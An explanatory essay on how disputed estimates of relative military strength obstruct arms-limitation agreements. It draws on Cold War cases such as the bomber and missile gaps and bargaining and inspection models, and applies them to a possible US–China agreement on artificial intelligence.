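# Disputed estimates of who is ahead as an obstacle to arms limitation, from the bomber gap to the US–China AI gap

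## Why does an arms limit depend on who is thought to be ahead?

In arms limitation, rival states agree to cap, cut or give up some part of their military power. Modern agreements usually limit the number of weapons or troops each side may have, such as warships, missile launchers or soldiers. Negotiators mostly base those numbers on what each side already has. Rivals who disagree about their present relative strength (the balance) may therefore lack a common starting point for a deal, even if both want one.

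Several such disagreements arose during the Cold War. The bomber gap was the mistaken belief of many US officials in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. The missile gap was a similar mistake about intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s. The window of vulnerability was the claim, from the late 1970s, that Soviet missiles would for some years be able to destroy most US land-based missiles in a surprise attack. NATO and Warsaw Pact negotiators in Vienna also argued for years over how many soldiers the Pact had. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. If the United States and China tried to limit it by agreement, they would need either a shared view of how far apart they are or a way to reach an agreement without one.

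### Unit, baseline and rule

A quantitative limit needs a unit of account, a baseline and a rule. The unit is what the negotiators count, the baseline is the agreed set of starting figures in that unit, and the rule turns those figures into limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their largest warships by total tonnage. For the totals to mean anything, the drafters had to define a ship's displacement, and they chose its weight when ready for sea, with crew and ammunition aboard but no fuel. Any unit also needs a counting rule, an agreed convention for which items are included and what counts as one. For example, a missile with ten warheads can count as one item or ten.

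Most arms limits follow one of four rules. To compare them, suppose state A has 1,000 missiles and state B has 500, but the negotiators mistakenly record 600 for B.

| Rule | What it uses from the baseline | Who gains if B's 500 missiles go down as 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: each side stays at what it has on a given date | Each side's own figure, which becomes its limit | B, which may build 100 more |
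| Ratio formula: one side's holdings are a set proportion of the other's | The proportion between the two figures | B, which may have 60% of A's force instead of 50% |
| Equal percentage cut (here 20%) | Each side's own figure, less the percentage | B, whose limit is 480, so that it scraps 20 missiles instead of 100 |
| Equal ceiling: one maximum for both (here 450) | Nothing for the limit itself, only the size of each side's cut | Neither in final holdings, though B scraps 50 missiles where A expected 150 |

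Of these formulas, only the ratio allows the error to grow. If A later builds up to 2,000 missiles, B is allowed 1,200, which is 200 more than the true proportion would allow. Even if negotiators choose a proportion for political reasons and ignore the present balance, B's allowance still depends on the count of A's missiles, so if A hides some, B is allowed fewer than the agreed proportion entitles it to.

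The effect of a mistaken baseline also depends on the treaty's wording. Suppose the treaty requires each side to destroy missiles equal to 20% of its baseline, without setting how many it may keep. B must then destroy 120 missiles and is left with 380, when an accurate baseline would have left it with 400. The percentage and the mistake are the same as in the table, but under this wording the mistake puts B at a disadvantage.

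The effect of an undercount is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the error is discovered. Suppose B has 500 missiles, but a freeze limits it to 400 because the other 100 were not counted. B must scrap those 100 if they are discovered, but keeps them if they stay hidden. A secret stock would defeat an equal ceiling just as easily.

A freeze can omit figures if it only bans new construction. Each side keeps what it has, and inspectors watch the factories instead of the stockpiles. But A's government still needs an estimate of B's force to decide whether the outcome is acceptable. Leaving figures out of an agreement therefore does not remove the need to estimate the balance before signing it.

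The rules also give governments different reasons to misstate the figures. Before a freeze, a state benefits if its rival accepts a high figure for the state's own forces, but before an equal ceiling it benefits from a low one, which makes its required cut look small. Overstating a rival's strength in a budget debate at home can backfire, because if that figure became the baseline of a freeze, the rival would be allowed to build up to it.

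### Morgenthau on the ratio

Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, put the ratio between states' armaments first among the problems of disarmament in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which became a standard textbook of international relations. He argued that states arm because they compete for power, and that the ratio largely decides who wins. They would therefore have to settle that competition before they could agree on a ratio. Britain and the United States could accept equal battle fleets in 1922 because they had no serious quarrel with each other. France and Germany could not agree at the World Disarmament Conference of the early 1930s, where Germany demanded equality and France wanted to stay ahead. Morgenthau treated the standard of comparison as a further problem, since even states that accept equality in principle must decide how much of one kind of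 force equals how much of another.

He kept to the political point in a later talk at Harvard, which the student newspaper reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*. He had little hope of total disarmament, but he thought that technological stability might bring a balance in which both superpowers had invulnerable attack forces. (If neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, the exact ratio matters a good deal less.)

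Morgenthau's argument is a serious alternative to the idea that disputed estimates block agreements. France and Germany disagreed mainly about what the balance should be, and much less about what it was, so better intelligence would have done little to help them agree. A disputed estimate is a plausible obstacle only where two governments could accept the same terms if they believed the same figures, which has to be checked case by case.

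### Four different troubles

People who call a balance "disputed" may mean any of four problems: uncertainty, disagreement, exaggeration or incommensurability (the lack of a common measure). These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A data dispute is a disagreement between negotiating parties about the forces of one of them, in which each side believes a different figure. This differs from uncertainty, where nobody knows the figure. Two governments can be very uncertain without disagreeing if both accept the same wide range, and they can then write a safety margin into the deal. They can also both be confident and hold estimates that are far apart. With weapons that already exist, true uncertainty is probably rarer than it looks, because the owner normally has a good idea of how many it has. The rival doesn't know, and has little reason to take the owner's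 word for it. Both may be uncertain about how many weapons the factories will deliver in five years, or how well any of them would work in a war.

An air force may deliberately inflate an estimate to get more aircraft, a candidate to create a campaign issue, or a government to make its enemies think it stronger than it is. New evidence may lead fewer people to believe the inflated figure, but it won't necessarily change what the exaggerator says, since he may have known the truth all along.

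Accurate counts of weapons may not settle who is ahead, because different kinds of forces have no common measure. Suppose A has more missile submarines and B has more heavy missiles on land. Both governments may accept every figure and still have no single number that shows who leads. *Whose balance?* (Müller and Albert 2020) bases its account of power politics on this problem. It argues that the value of a given kind of force varies with the circumstances and becomes known only after the force is used. Scholars usually test old assessments against the outcomes of wars, but NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought each other, so there was no outcome to test against. Political elites also tend to stress the measures on which their own side does well, which they can do without falsifying any figures. The paper cites political scientist William Wohlforth's finding that the Soviet Union emphasised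 military capabilities during the Cold War, while the United States put more weight on economic and technical resources.

Müller and Albert go further, arguing that there are no objective measures of power, although they allow that analysts can tell plausible readings from implausible ones. But an arms limit requires only a count of something, not a measure of power in general, and the number of Soviet heavy bombers on a given date was a fact, whatever the bombers were worth. The constructivist argument that states make the balance partly by the way they define it is therefore more convincing about which things to count than about how many of them there are.

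### Count, projection and judgement

An estimate can be a count of what exists, a projection of what will exist or a judgement of what the forces can do. It is easy to confuse the three in public debate. Better cameras improve a count, but they help less with a projection, which also depends on production decisions that the rival may not have made yet. Suppose analysts see 50 bombers and a factory, but have to guess how fast the factory will work. If it makes five bombers a month, there will be 230 in three years, and if it makes fifteen a month, there will be 590. A judgement of capability requires still more assumptions. For missiles, these include assumptions about their accuracy and reliability, the strength of the silos they would have to destroy, and what the other side would do in the meantime.

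The bomber gap and the missile gap were mainly errors of projection. The window of vulnerability was mainly a matter of judgement, because by then hardly anyone disputed the number of Soviet missiles and people argued instead about what they could destroy. Estimates of who is ahead in AI also involve a count of the chips now installed in a country's data centres, a projection of the chips it will have in two years, and a judgement of what its models can do.

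Where a government thinks it stands affects which limits it will favor. If it thinks it is already behind, it has reason to refuse a freeze, because a freeze would keep it there. If it thinks it is ahead but about to be overtaken, it should find a freeze attractive, at least if it trusts the other side to comply. "The rival is winning" can mean either, so we can't tell from an alarming estimate alone whether those who believe it should want a deal.

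### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence services, general staffs and think tanks produce most estimates of who is ahead. According to Müller and Albert, they use "bean counts" (simple tallies of equipment), scenarios and wargames. In AI, private research organisations produce many of the public estimates.

The best-known product in the Cold War cases is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The first dates from the autumn of 1950, according to the National Intelligence Council, the US body that now produces them, which describes them as looking ahead to the likely course of events. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) sets out the modern procedure. Officials agree terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies go over it, and the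 agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider the result. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or in a footnote. (The director's post dates only from 2005. In the Cold War the Director of Central Intelligence issued the estimates.)

An NIE covers only foreign developments, so it supplies at most half of a net assessment, which compares US and foreign forces directly. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of the problems this can cause, although the documents in that case were not NIEs. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that the coming war with Iraq would last six months or more and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war ended within days. A former staff member complained that the Senate intelligence committee had received no information on US capabilities,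 such as the plan to use stealth aircraft, and no comparison of the two forces.

The Congressional Research Service reports that Cold War NIEs on Soviet strategic forces provided an agreed set of figures, which US officials relied on to plan their own forces and negotiate treaties. It also quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials who thought that, with few exceptions, NIEs had not counted for much in policy, although readers often used them to promote their own agendas. Both accounts may be right, since secret collection gave the agencies a real advantage over outsiders on Soviet missile forces, and a treaty delegation cannot work without figures. But US agencies had agreed on these figures among themselves, without Moscow.

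Agreement among agencies is also weak evidence of accuracy. The 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction reflected a consensus that Iraq was set on rebuilding its programmes, and much of the evidence behind it later proved deficient. An agency's interests can also affect its estimates. An air force that helps estimate the enemy's bombers, for example, also requests bombers of its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives sometimes shape the conclusions, for instance when a judgement about a threat has significant implications for the size and make-up of US forces.

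While two states are only arming against each other, each can work from its own estimate of the balance and ignore the other's. Once they negotiate a numerical limit, they need figures that both will accept, so they have to address the difference between their estimates. Müller and Albert found this pattern in the disputes over conventional forces and shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe during the last two decades of the Cold War. Arms talks at first intensified the argument about the balance, and eventually helped to resolve it by producing a shared understanding. Two disputes from one confrontation are a small sample. The resolution also came in the later 1980s, when Soviet policy was changing partly for other reasons, so the talks may deserve less credit than Müller and Albert give them.

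## How can a disagreement about the balance stop a deal?

Two rivals may both want to spend less on weapons and still fail to agree, because each expects to do well without an agreement. The usual explanation comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when both would be better off accepting the likely result without the deaths and expense. Arms races raise the same question. If A and B each build 500 more missiles and end up in the same relative position as before, they could have agreed to build none and kept the money.

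### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. These splits are the bargaining range, the terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. But if each is certain of winning, both value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives each of them that much.

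To apply this to arms limits, let 1 stand for the whole advantage that A and B are competing for. If the competition goes on, A expects to end up with a share $p_A$ of it and to pay a cost $c_A$, measured in the same units. The competition is then worth $p_A - c_A$ to A, and $p_B - c_B$ to B. An agreement that gives A a share $x$ leaves $1 - x$ for B. A will sign if $x$ is at least $p_A - c_A$, and B will sign if $x$ is at most $1 - p_B + c_B$. Some $x$ meets both conditions only if

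$$p_A + p_B \le 1 + c_A + c_B$$

If the two governments agree on how the race would turn out, their expected shares add up to 1 and there is always a range of deals both would accept, as wide as their combined costs of racing. Optimism narrows that range because the expected shares then add up to more than 1. Suppose A expects 0.70, B expects 0.45, and the race would cost each of them 0.05. A will accept no less than 0.65. B will accept no less than 0.40, which leaves at most 0.60 for A, so there is no deal. If the race would cost each of them 0.10 instead, A will accept 0.60 and B will concede up to 0.65, so both would accept any share for A between 0.60 and 0.65. Their beliefs are as far apart as before, but the higher costs make each side willing to accept less.

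So a disagreement blocks a deal only if it is larger than the two costs together. These costs are measured relative to what is at stake, so a government that expects an enormous prize will regard even a very expensive race as cheap. The same difference between two estimates could therefore block a deal in one competition but not in another. The model also leaves out how each government converts a share of the advantage into a share of the missiles, which depends on the judgements of capability that are hardest to check. Fearon also assumes that the states dislike gambling or are indifferent to it, and that they can divide the stakes as finely as they like.

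Negotiations can also break down when both sides agree about the balance. Suppose both expect A to get 0.60 from a race, but A doesn't know whether the race would cost B 0.05 or 0.15. B would concede up to 0.65 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. If A holds out for 0.75, it may get a better deal or none. Powell (2006) calls this a trade-off between risk and return. In other cases both sides know of terms they would prefer to a race, but neither trusts the other to keep to them once the other's position has improved. Fearon treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war. So when a negotiation fails after a dispute about estimates, the dispute alone doesn't show what caused the failure.

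### When both sides think they are behind

Pessimism about existing forces can stop a deal, even though the inequality implies that pessimism helps, since a side that expects to do badly will settle for less. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles, believe the other has 130, and demand at least parity. A freeze would keep them equal, but each thinks it would be stuck at 100 against 130, so both refuse a freeze they would accept if they knew the true numbers.

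The inequality misses this because it uses the estimates only to value the competition. Under a freeze, they affect the value of the deal too. A believes that the freeze would give it 100 missiles out of 230, or about 43% of the total. Treat that, for simplicity, as its share of the advantage. If A expects to build its way up to half at a cost of 0.05, the race is worth 0.45 to it and it refuses the freeze. If catching up would cost 0.10, the race is worth only 0.40, and A should accept the freeze even though it thinks it is behind. (A government that has promised its voters parity will probably refuse either way.)

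An equal ceiling of 100 missiles would satisfy both sides when they signed it. But each would then expect the other to destroy 30 missiles that don't exist, and would suspect cheating when the other destroyed none.

### Why the two sides do not compare figures

In that example each side knows its own number, so the problem would disappear if they exchanged figures and believed each other. Fearon makes a similar point in general terms, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. Two rational governments can therefore disagree about the odds only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. Fearon recognises that governments may also disagree because leaders believe their own propaganda, or because competent analysts reach different conclusions about something as complicated as the effect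 of a new weapon. He sets both causes aside as departures from full rationality. Disagreement between analysts may matter a good deal for arms limits, however, because exchanging figures would not settle it.

Governments that could share what they know often have reasons not to. Suppose state A's offer to state B depended on what B said about its own strength. B would then say whatever brought the best offer, true or not, and A, knowing this, would ignore it. Fearon shows that talk alone changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker state would be unwilling to imitate. One of his examples is building weapons, which is awkward for arms control because a state would have to start pulling ahead in an arms race to show convincingly that it would win.

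States exaggerate their strength to win concessions, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did with his missiles, and they hide strengths that would be less useful if the enemy knew about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent, and the Tsar's government saw no need for real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence on the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon admits that he had not worked out the theory of this kind of concealment, so the case illustrates a plausible mechanism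 more than it confirms a result.

A weak state has a simpler reason for secrecy. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Arms talks add to these motives, because the figures then determine who has to give something up. This may partly explain Müller and Albert's finding that negotiation at first sharpens the argument about the balance.

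A disagreement about the balance does not always stop a deal. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a given case. Rivals nearly always have secrets and reasons to lie, but they sometimes sign agreements anyway.

### Inspection and exposure

The obvious remedy is to let the other side come and look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse. In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming or attacking. They could instead make a deal in which B does not arm and A offers it better terms on the issues they dispute. An attempt to arm costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$. Let $G$ be what B gains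 from new weapons compared with its position after the deal collapses, and $S$ the most that A can offer for compliance, which B loses if A finds out. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, B keeps the deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1 - \lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Suppose $G$ is 10, $\lambda$ is 0.2, $k$ is 1 and $S$ is 2. Cheating is then worth 1 to B before any penalty. The expected penalty is 0.4 + 1.6$\tau$, so A needs at least a 37.5% chance of catching a failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's own satellites and spies can meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

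If they can't, B has to open up. Inspections raise $\tau$, but they may also show A where B's forces are, how good they are and how to attack them. Beyond a certain level of openness, A would gain more by using that information against B than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum for $\tau$, the security requirement. If the maximum in the example is 50%, any detection rate from 37.5% to 50% will support an agreement, but if it is 30%, none will. Without this trade-off between transparency and security, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is for B to cheat.

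In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides know everything except whether B is currently arming, so they have no dispute about the present balance. The model therefore offers a rival explanation, in which arms control fails because there is no safe way to check compliance, even if everyone accepts the baseline. In practice the two explanations overlap, because inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden missiles can usually also count the permitted ones. A state that keeps inspectors out for fear of exposure therefore also leaves a data dispute unsettled.

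Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case of this. It had no weapons of mass destruction left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. He had grounds for suspicion, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, so Iraq's attempt to protect Saddam's security helped to sustain a false estimate of its weapons.

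Coe and Vaynman also use the trade-off to explain why the great powers limited warships between the world wars, but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long. But civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they might show France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth. Coe and Vaynman blame this resistance for the failure of general disarmament. Morgenthau offers a competing explanation, that France and Germany wanted incompatible ratios, and inspections could not have made Germany content with inferiority. The evidence about inspections explains why a limit would have been hard to enforce, but it is weaker evidence that the powers would otherwise have agreed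 on one.

The talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 are better evidence, because the proposed method of inspection changed between rounds. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States asked for intrusive inspection of a single production site. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments now thought the risk acceptable and signed. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, so the new procedure may not be the only reason the two sides agreed.

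According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, since other obstacles were present in all three.

### A minority that can block ratification

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of 100 can stop it. Suppose US intelligence estimates that a rival has between 90 and 130 missiles, with 100 as the best estimate, and the president negotiates a freeze with the US force at 100. If 66 senators go by the best estimate and vote for the treaty, but the other 34 go by the top of the range and vote against it, it fails. The opponents need to show only that nobody can rule out 130 missiles, not that 130 is likely, and the rival's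 secrecy makes that easier.

A disputed estimate can therefore stop a treaty even if the two governments accept the same figures. Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opposition is a serious obstacle only because the trade-off usually keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy the hawks. That seems right for senators who really fear cheating, but others object to the limit itself. Wolfsthal (2020) describes American critics who see nuclear deals as an unnecessary constraint on US freedom of action, and analysts who think that treaties needing Senate approval have no future. Such critics may cite a high estimate because it helps their case, and they would look for another argument if it fell. One way to tell the two groups apart is to see whether opponents change their position when the estimate changes.

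### Mistakes that help

The political scientist Eric Grynaviski argues in *Constructive Illusions* (2014) that false beliefs can also help states cooperate, contrary to the conventional view that accurate perceptions promote cooperation. He argues that states sometimes cooperate because they wrongly believe that they understand each other. Better understanding can then end the cooperation by exposing conflicts of interest, identity or ideology, according to a summary in The Page 99 Test's *Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), which quotes the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on "a superb agreement based on complete misunderstanding". Grynaviski's evidence is US–Soviet cooperation between 1972 and 1979, according to George Washington University's *Constructive Illusions* (2014), and one chapter is about the 1972 treaty that limited anti-ballistic missile defences.

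Even people on the same side of a negotiation may want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage all at once when it negotiated that treaty. The treaty's supporters could agree on its text without settling which of these goals it was meant to serve.

Grynaviski writes about mistakes over the other side's position, but a miscount can have a similar effect. Suppose A has 100 missiles and B has 130, but A believes B also has 100. A insists on parity, so it signs a freeze it would have refused had it known the true count. B knows its own number and has no reason to correct A. Once A improves its satellites and discovers the difference, it may feel cheated and leave the deal. Whether a miscount helps or hurts the chances of a freeze therefore depends on whether A underestimates or overestimates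 B.

Uncertainty that both sides admit to may also help. In her later book on political change and arms control, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries to build artificial superintelligence, and includes uncertainty about whether the technology is possible at all. A confident front-runner might otherwise choose to race, but this uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. In the inequality, doubts that lower both $p_A$ and $p_B$ leave more room for a deal.

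### Does better information make a race safer?

Two models of technology races address what happens if rivals learn how far ahead they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the level of safety the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity.

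With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and the highest enmity, $e = 1$, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know they are close cut safety to get ahead. If they know only their own strength, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. Knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is lower. With $e$ and the maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if the teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know both.

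Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which better performance raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. If luck matters enough, a small lead isn't worth much extra danger, and a state that sees a close rival has less reason to cut corners on safety. Public information is then safer than private information, and the earlier result holds only in highly decisive races. In the case the paper plots, public and private information are equally risky when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

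The historical examples in the paper fit both effects. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned it was behind but close, and put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. These cases are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate its predictions.

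More importantly for arms limits, in neither model can the rivals make an agreement. Both models measure the danger of an unregulated race, so they can't show whether a disputed balance makes a treaty less likely. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy may reduce the danger of a race and still damage the trust that an agreement requires. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and considers whether they can tell if a rival has stopped. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if the others do, but if they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition. Knowing who has stopped therefore makes a race easier to end, even though knowing who is ahead may make it more dangerous. An inspection that shows whether a rival is complying, but not how advanced its technology is, would avoid some of the danger in the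 first two models and would probably expose fewer secrets.

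## Did the bomber gap and the missile gap prevent agreements?

If a mistaken estimate blocked an agreement, there should be terms that a government would have accepted if it had not believed the estimate. The two gaps of the 1950s are a fair test because declassified documents show how wrong the American estimates were, and American and Soviet diplomats were discussing disarmament for most of the time that officials believed those estimates.

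### Ten bombers flown past twice

US analysts had few sources inside the Soviet Union, so they paid close attention to Soviet air displays in Moscow. They expected Soviet designers to progress slowly from a copy of the wartime American B-29 to a modern jet, and in 1954 they projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Then, at a display in 1955, observers saw what looked like at least twenty Bisons, four-engined jets comparable to the American B-52. Because an air force never has all its aircraft fit to fly on the same day, twenty in the air suggested a total of up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past more than once in different formations, and they were probably all the Bisons that existed. (The CIA history places this at the Aviation Day show in one passage and seems to place it at May Day in another.) That July,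 the Soviet air force also showed three of a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear.

Forty bombers were few compared with the American force, but the alarm was over how many more Soviet factories might build. Because so many Bisons had appeared so soon, analysts presumed that the factories were working fast and would keep up that pace. In March 1956 the US agencies projected in a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), that the Soviet force would grow from about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears that January to about 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To do so, Soviet factories would have had to deliver about 15 heavy bombers a month.

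The agencies admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate with confidence how large a force Moscow planned. They reasoned partly from what they thought Soviet leaders would want. They expected those leaders to feel bound to threaten US nuclear bases, and to build a lot of bombers because they would have to rely mainly on aircraft until their missiles were ready. The agencies also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what it did.

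The correction of the bomber estimate began with the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. The U-2 photographs showed none at any of the nine bomber bases they covered, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. According to a CIA account reproduced on a museum page called *Metz, France*, the flights ended the controversy.

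The estimates came down more slowly than that, because photographs of airfields improved the count of existing bombers but not the projections of future ones. In May 1957 the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. That was about what the agencies had counted sixteen months earlier, and less than half of the 220 they had projected for mid-1957. The board that drafted the estimates also doubted the projection of 800 for mid-1960, but preferred to gather evidence for several more months before replacing it. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison that the president's son made for the White House staff, records the next two reductions. The agencies did not conclude until 1958 that Moscow had probably given up the idea of a rapid build-up with these aircraft.

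| When US agencies made the estimate | Soviet heavy bombers expected |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 in mid-1959 (jets only) |
| March 1956 | About 700 in mid-1959 |
| Later in 1956 | About 800 in mid-1960 |
| 1957 | 250–450 in 1959 and 400–600 in 1960 (with tankers) |
| 1958 | 100–150 in 1959 and 100–200 in 1960 (with tankers) |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range bomber force through the Cold War. The United States built more than 2,000 B-47 medium bombers and almost 750 B-52s.

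### What was on the table from 1955 to 1957

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to photograph them from the air. The proposal did not limit weapons, so it needed no baseline, although the photographs would have been a good way to establish one.

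The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower the same day that he regarded the plan as espionage. Soviet officials later added that a large country could hide anything from the air, that the plan ignored American bases on foreign soil, and that it offered inspection without disarmament. Khrushchev probably had another reason, which he couldn't give in public. Ten Bisons could pass for twenty only while foreigners couldn't count them on the ground. The Soviet refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security well, because flights that reassured Washington about a surprise attack would also have revealed how weak the Soviet bomber force was and where its planes were.

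Soviet secrecy therefore helps explain both the inflated estimate and the refusal, but the estimate did not cause the refusal. It may even have helped produce the offer, since Eisenhower's advisers wanted some form of inspection partly because they feared a surprise attack. The answer also mattered less to Eisenhower than it seemed. He had approved developing the U-2 eight months earlier, and he later said he had expected Moscow to refuse.

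The main disarmament talks took place in London, in a United Nations subcommittee of the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union. The best-known figures in these talks were ceilings on the number of soldiers, which did not depend on estimates of Soviet bombers. In May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted ceilings the West had suggested, of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. That September the United States withdrew support for all its earlier positions while it reviewed its policy, and in 1956 it proposed 2.5 million instead.

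US officials had a better reason to retreat than the Soviet air displays, although the retreat came suspiciously soon after them. By 1955 neither side knew how to find nuclear weapons that the other had already made and hidden, a difficulty the Soviet proposal of May had acknowledged. An accurate count of Bison bombers would not have solved that problem.

By 1957 the subcommittee had turned to smaller measures. The Soviet Union accepted aerial photography in principle, starting with a strip of Europe 800 kilometres deep on either side of the line between the alliances. The Western package of August 1957 tied a pause in nuclear tests to an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Moscow wanted the pause by itself. It had a much smaller stock of nuclear material than the United States, so a halt in production would have left it behind. The talks broke down in September, with the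 two sides disagreeing about which measures to link and about inequalities that both recognised.

### From 500 missiles to a handful

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the end of the year the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs for 1960 and Air Force intelligence projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By early 1960 the CIA expected 36 by the end of that year, but the Soviet Union had deployed only two by then. The first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union.

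*Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter wrote for their agency, compares the intelligence agencies' February 1960 projections with the number of launchers that later analysis found. Its figure for mid-1960 is four launchers, while the Arms Control Association gives two missiles, perhaps because they used different counting rules, but this difference is small compared with the error in the projections.

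| Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Projected by most agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Projected by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The early figures described what Soviet industry could produce rather than what analysts expected it to produce. Politicians compared this possible Soviet force with what the United States planned to build, and found a gap. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence, testified in 1959 that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies had started to estimate what Moscow probably intended, and that on this basis there was no gap.

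To the administration's critics, this change of yardstick looked like an election-year trick. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing on 29 January, said he wanted to know why the yardstick had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, answered that the evidence had changed too, and he had a point. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more missile tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. The panel gave up the idea of a Soviet crash programme and concluded that Moscow was proceeding at a deliberate pace.

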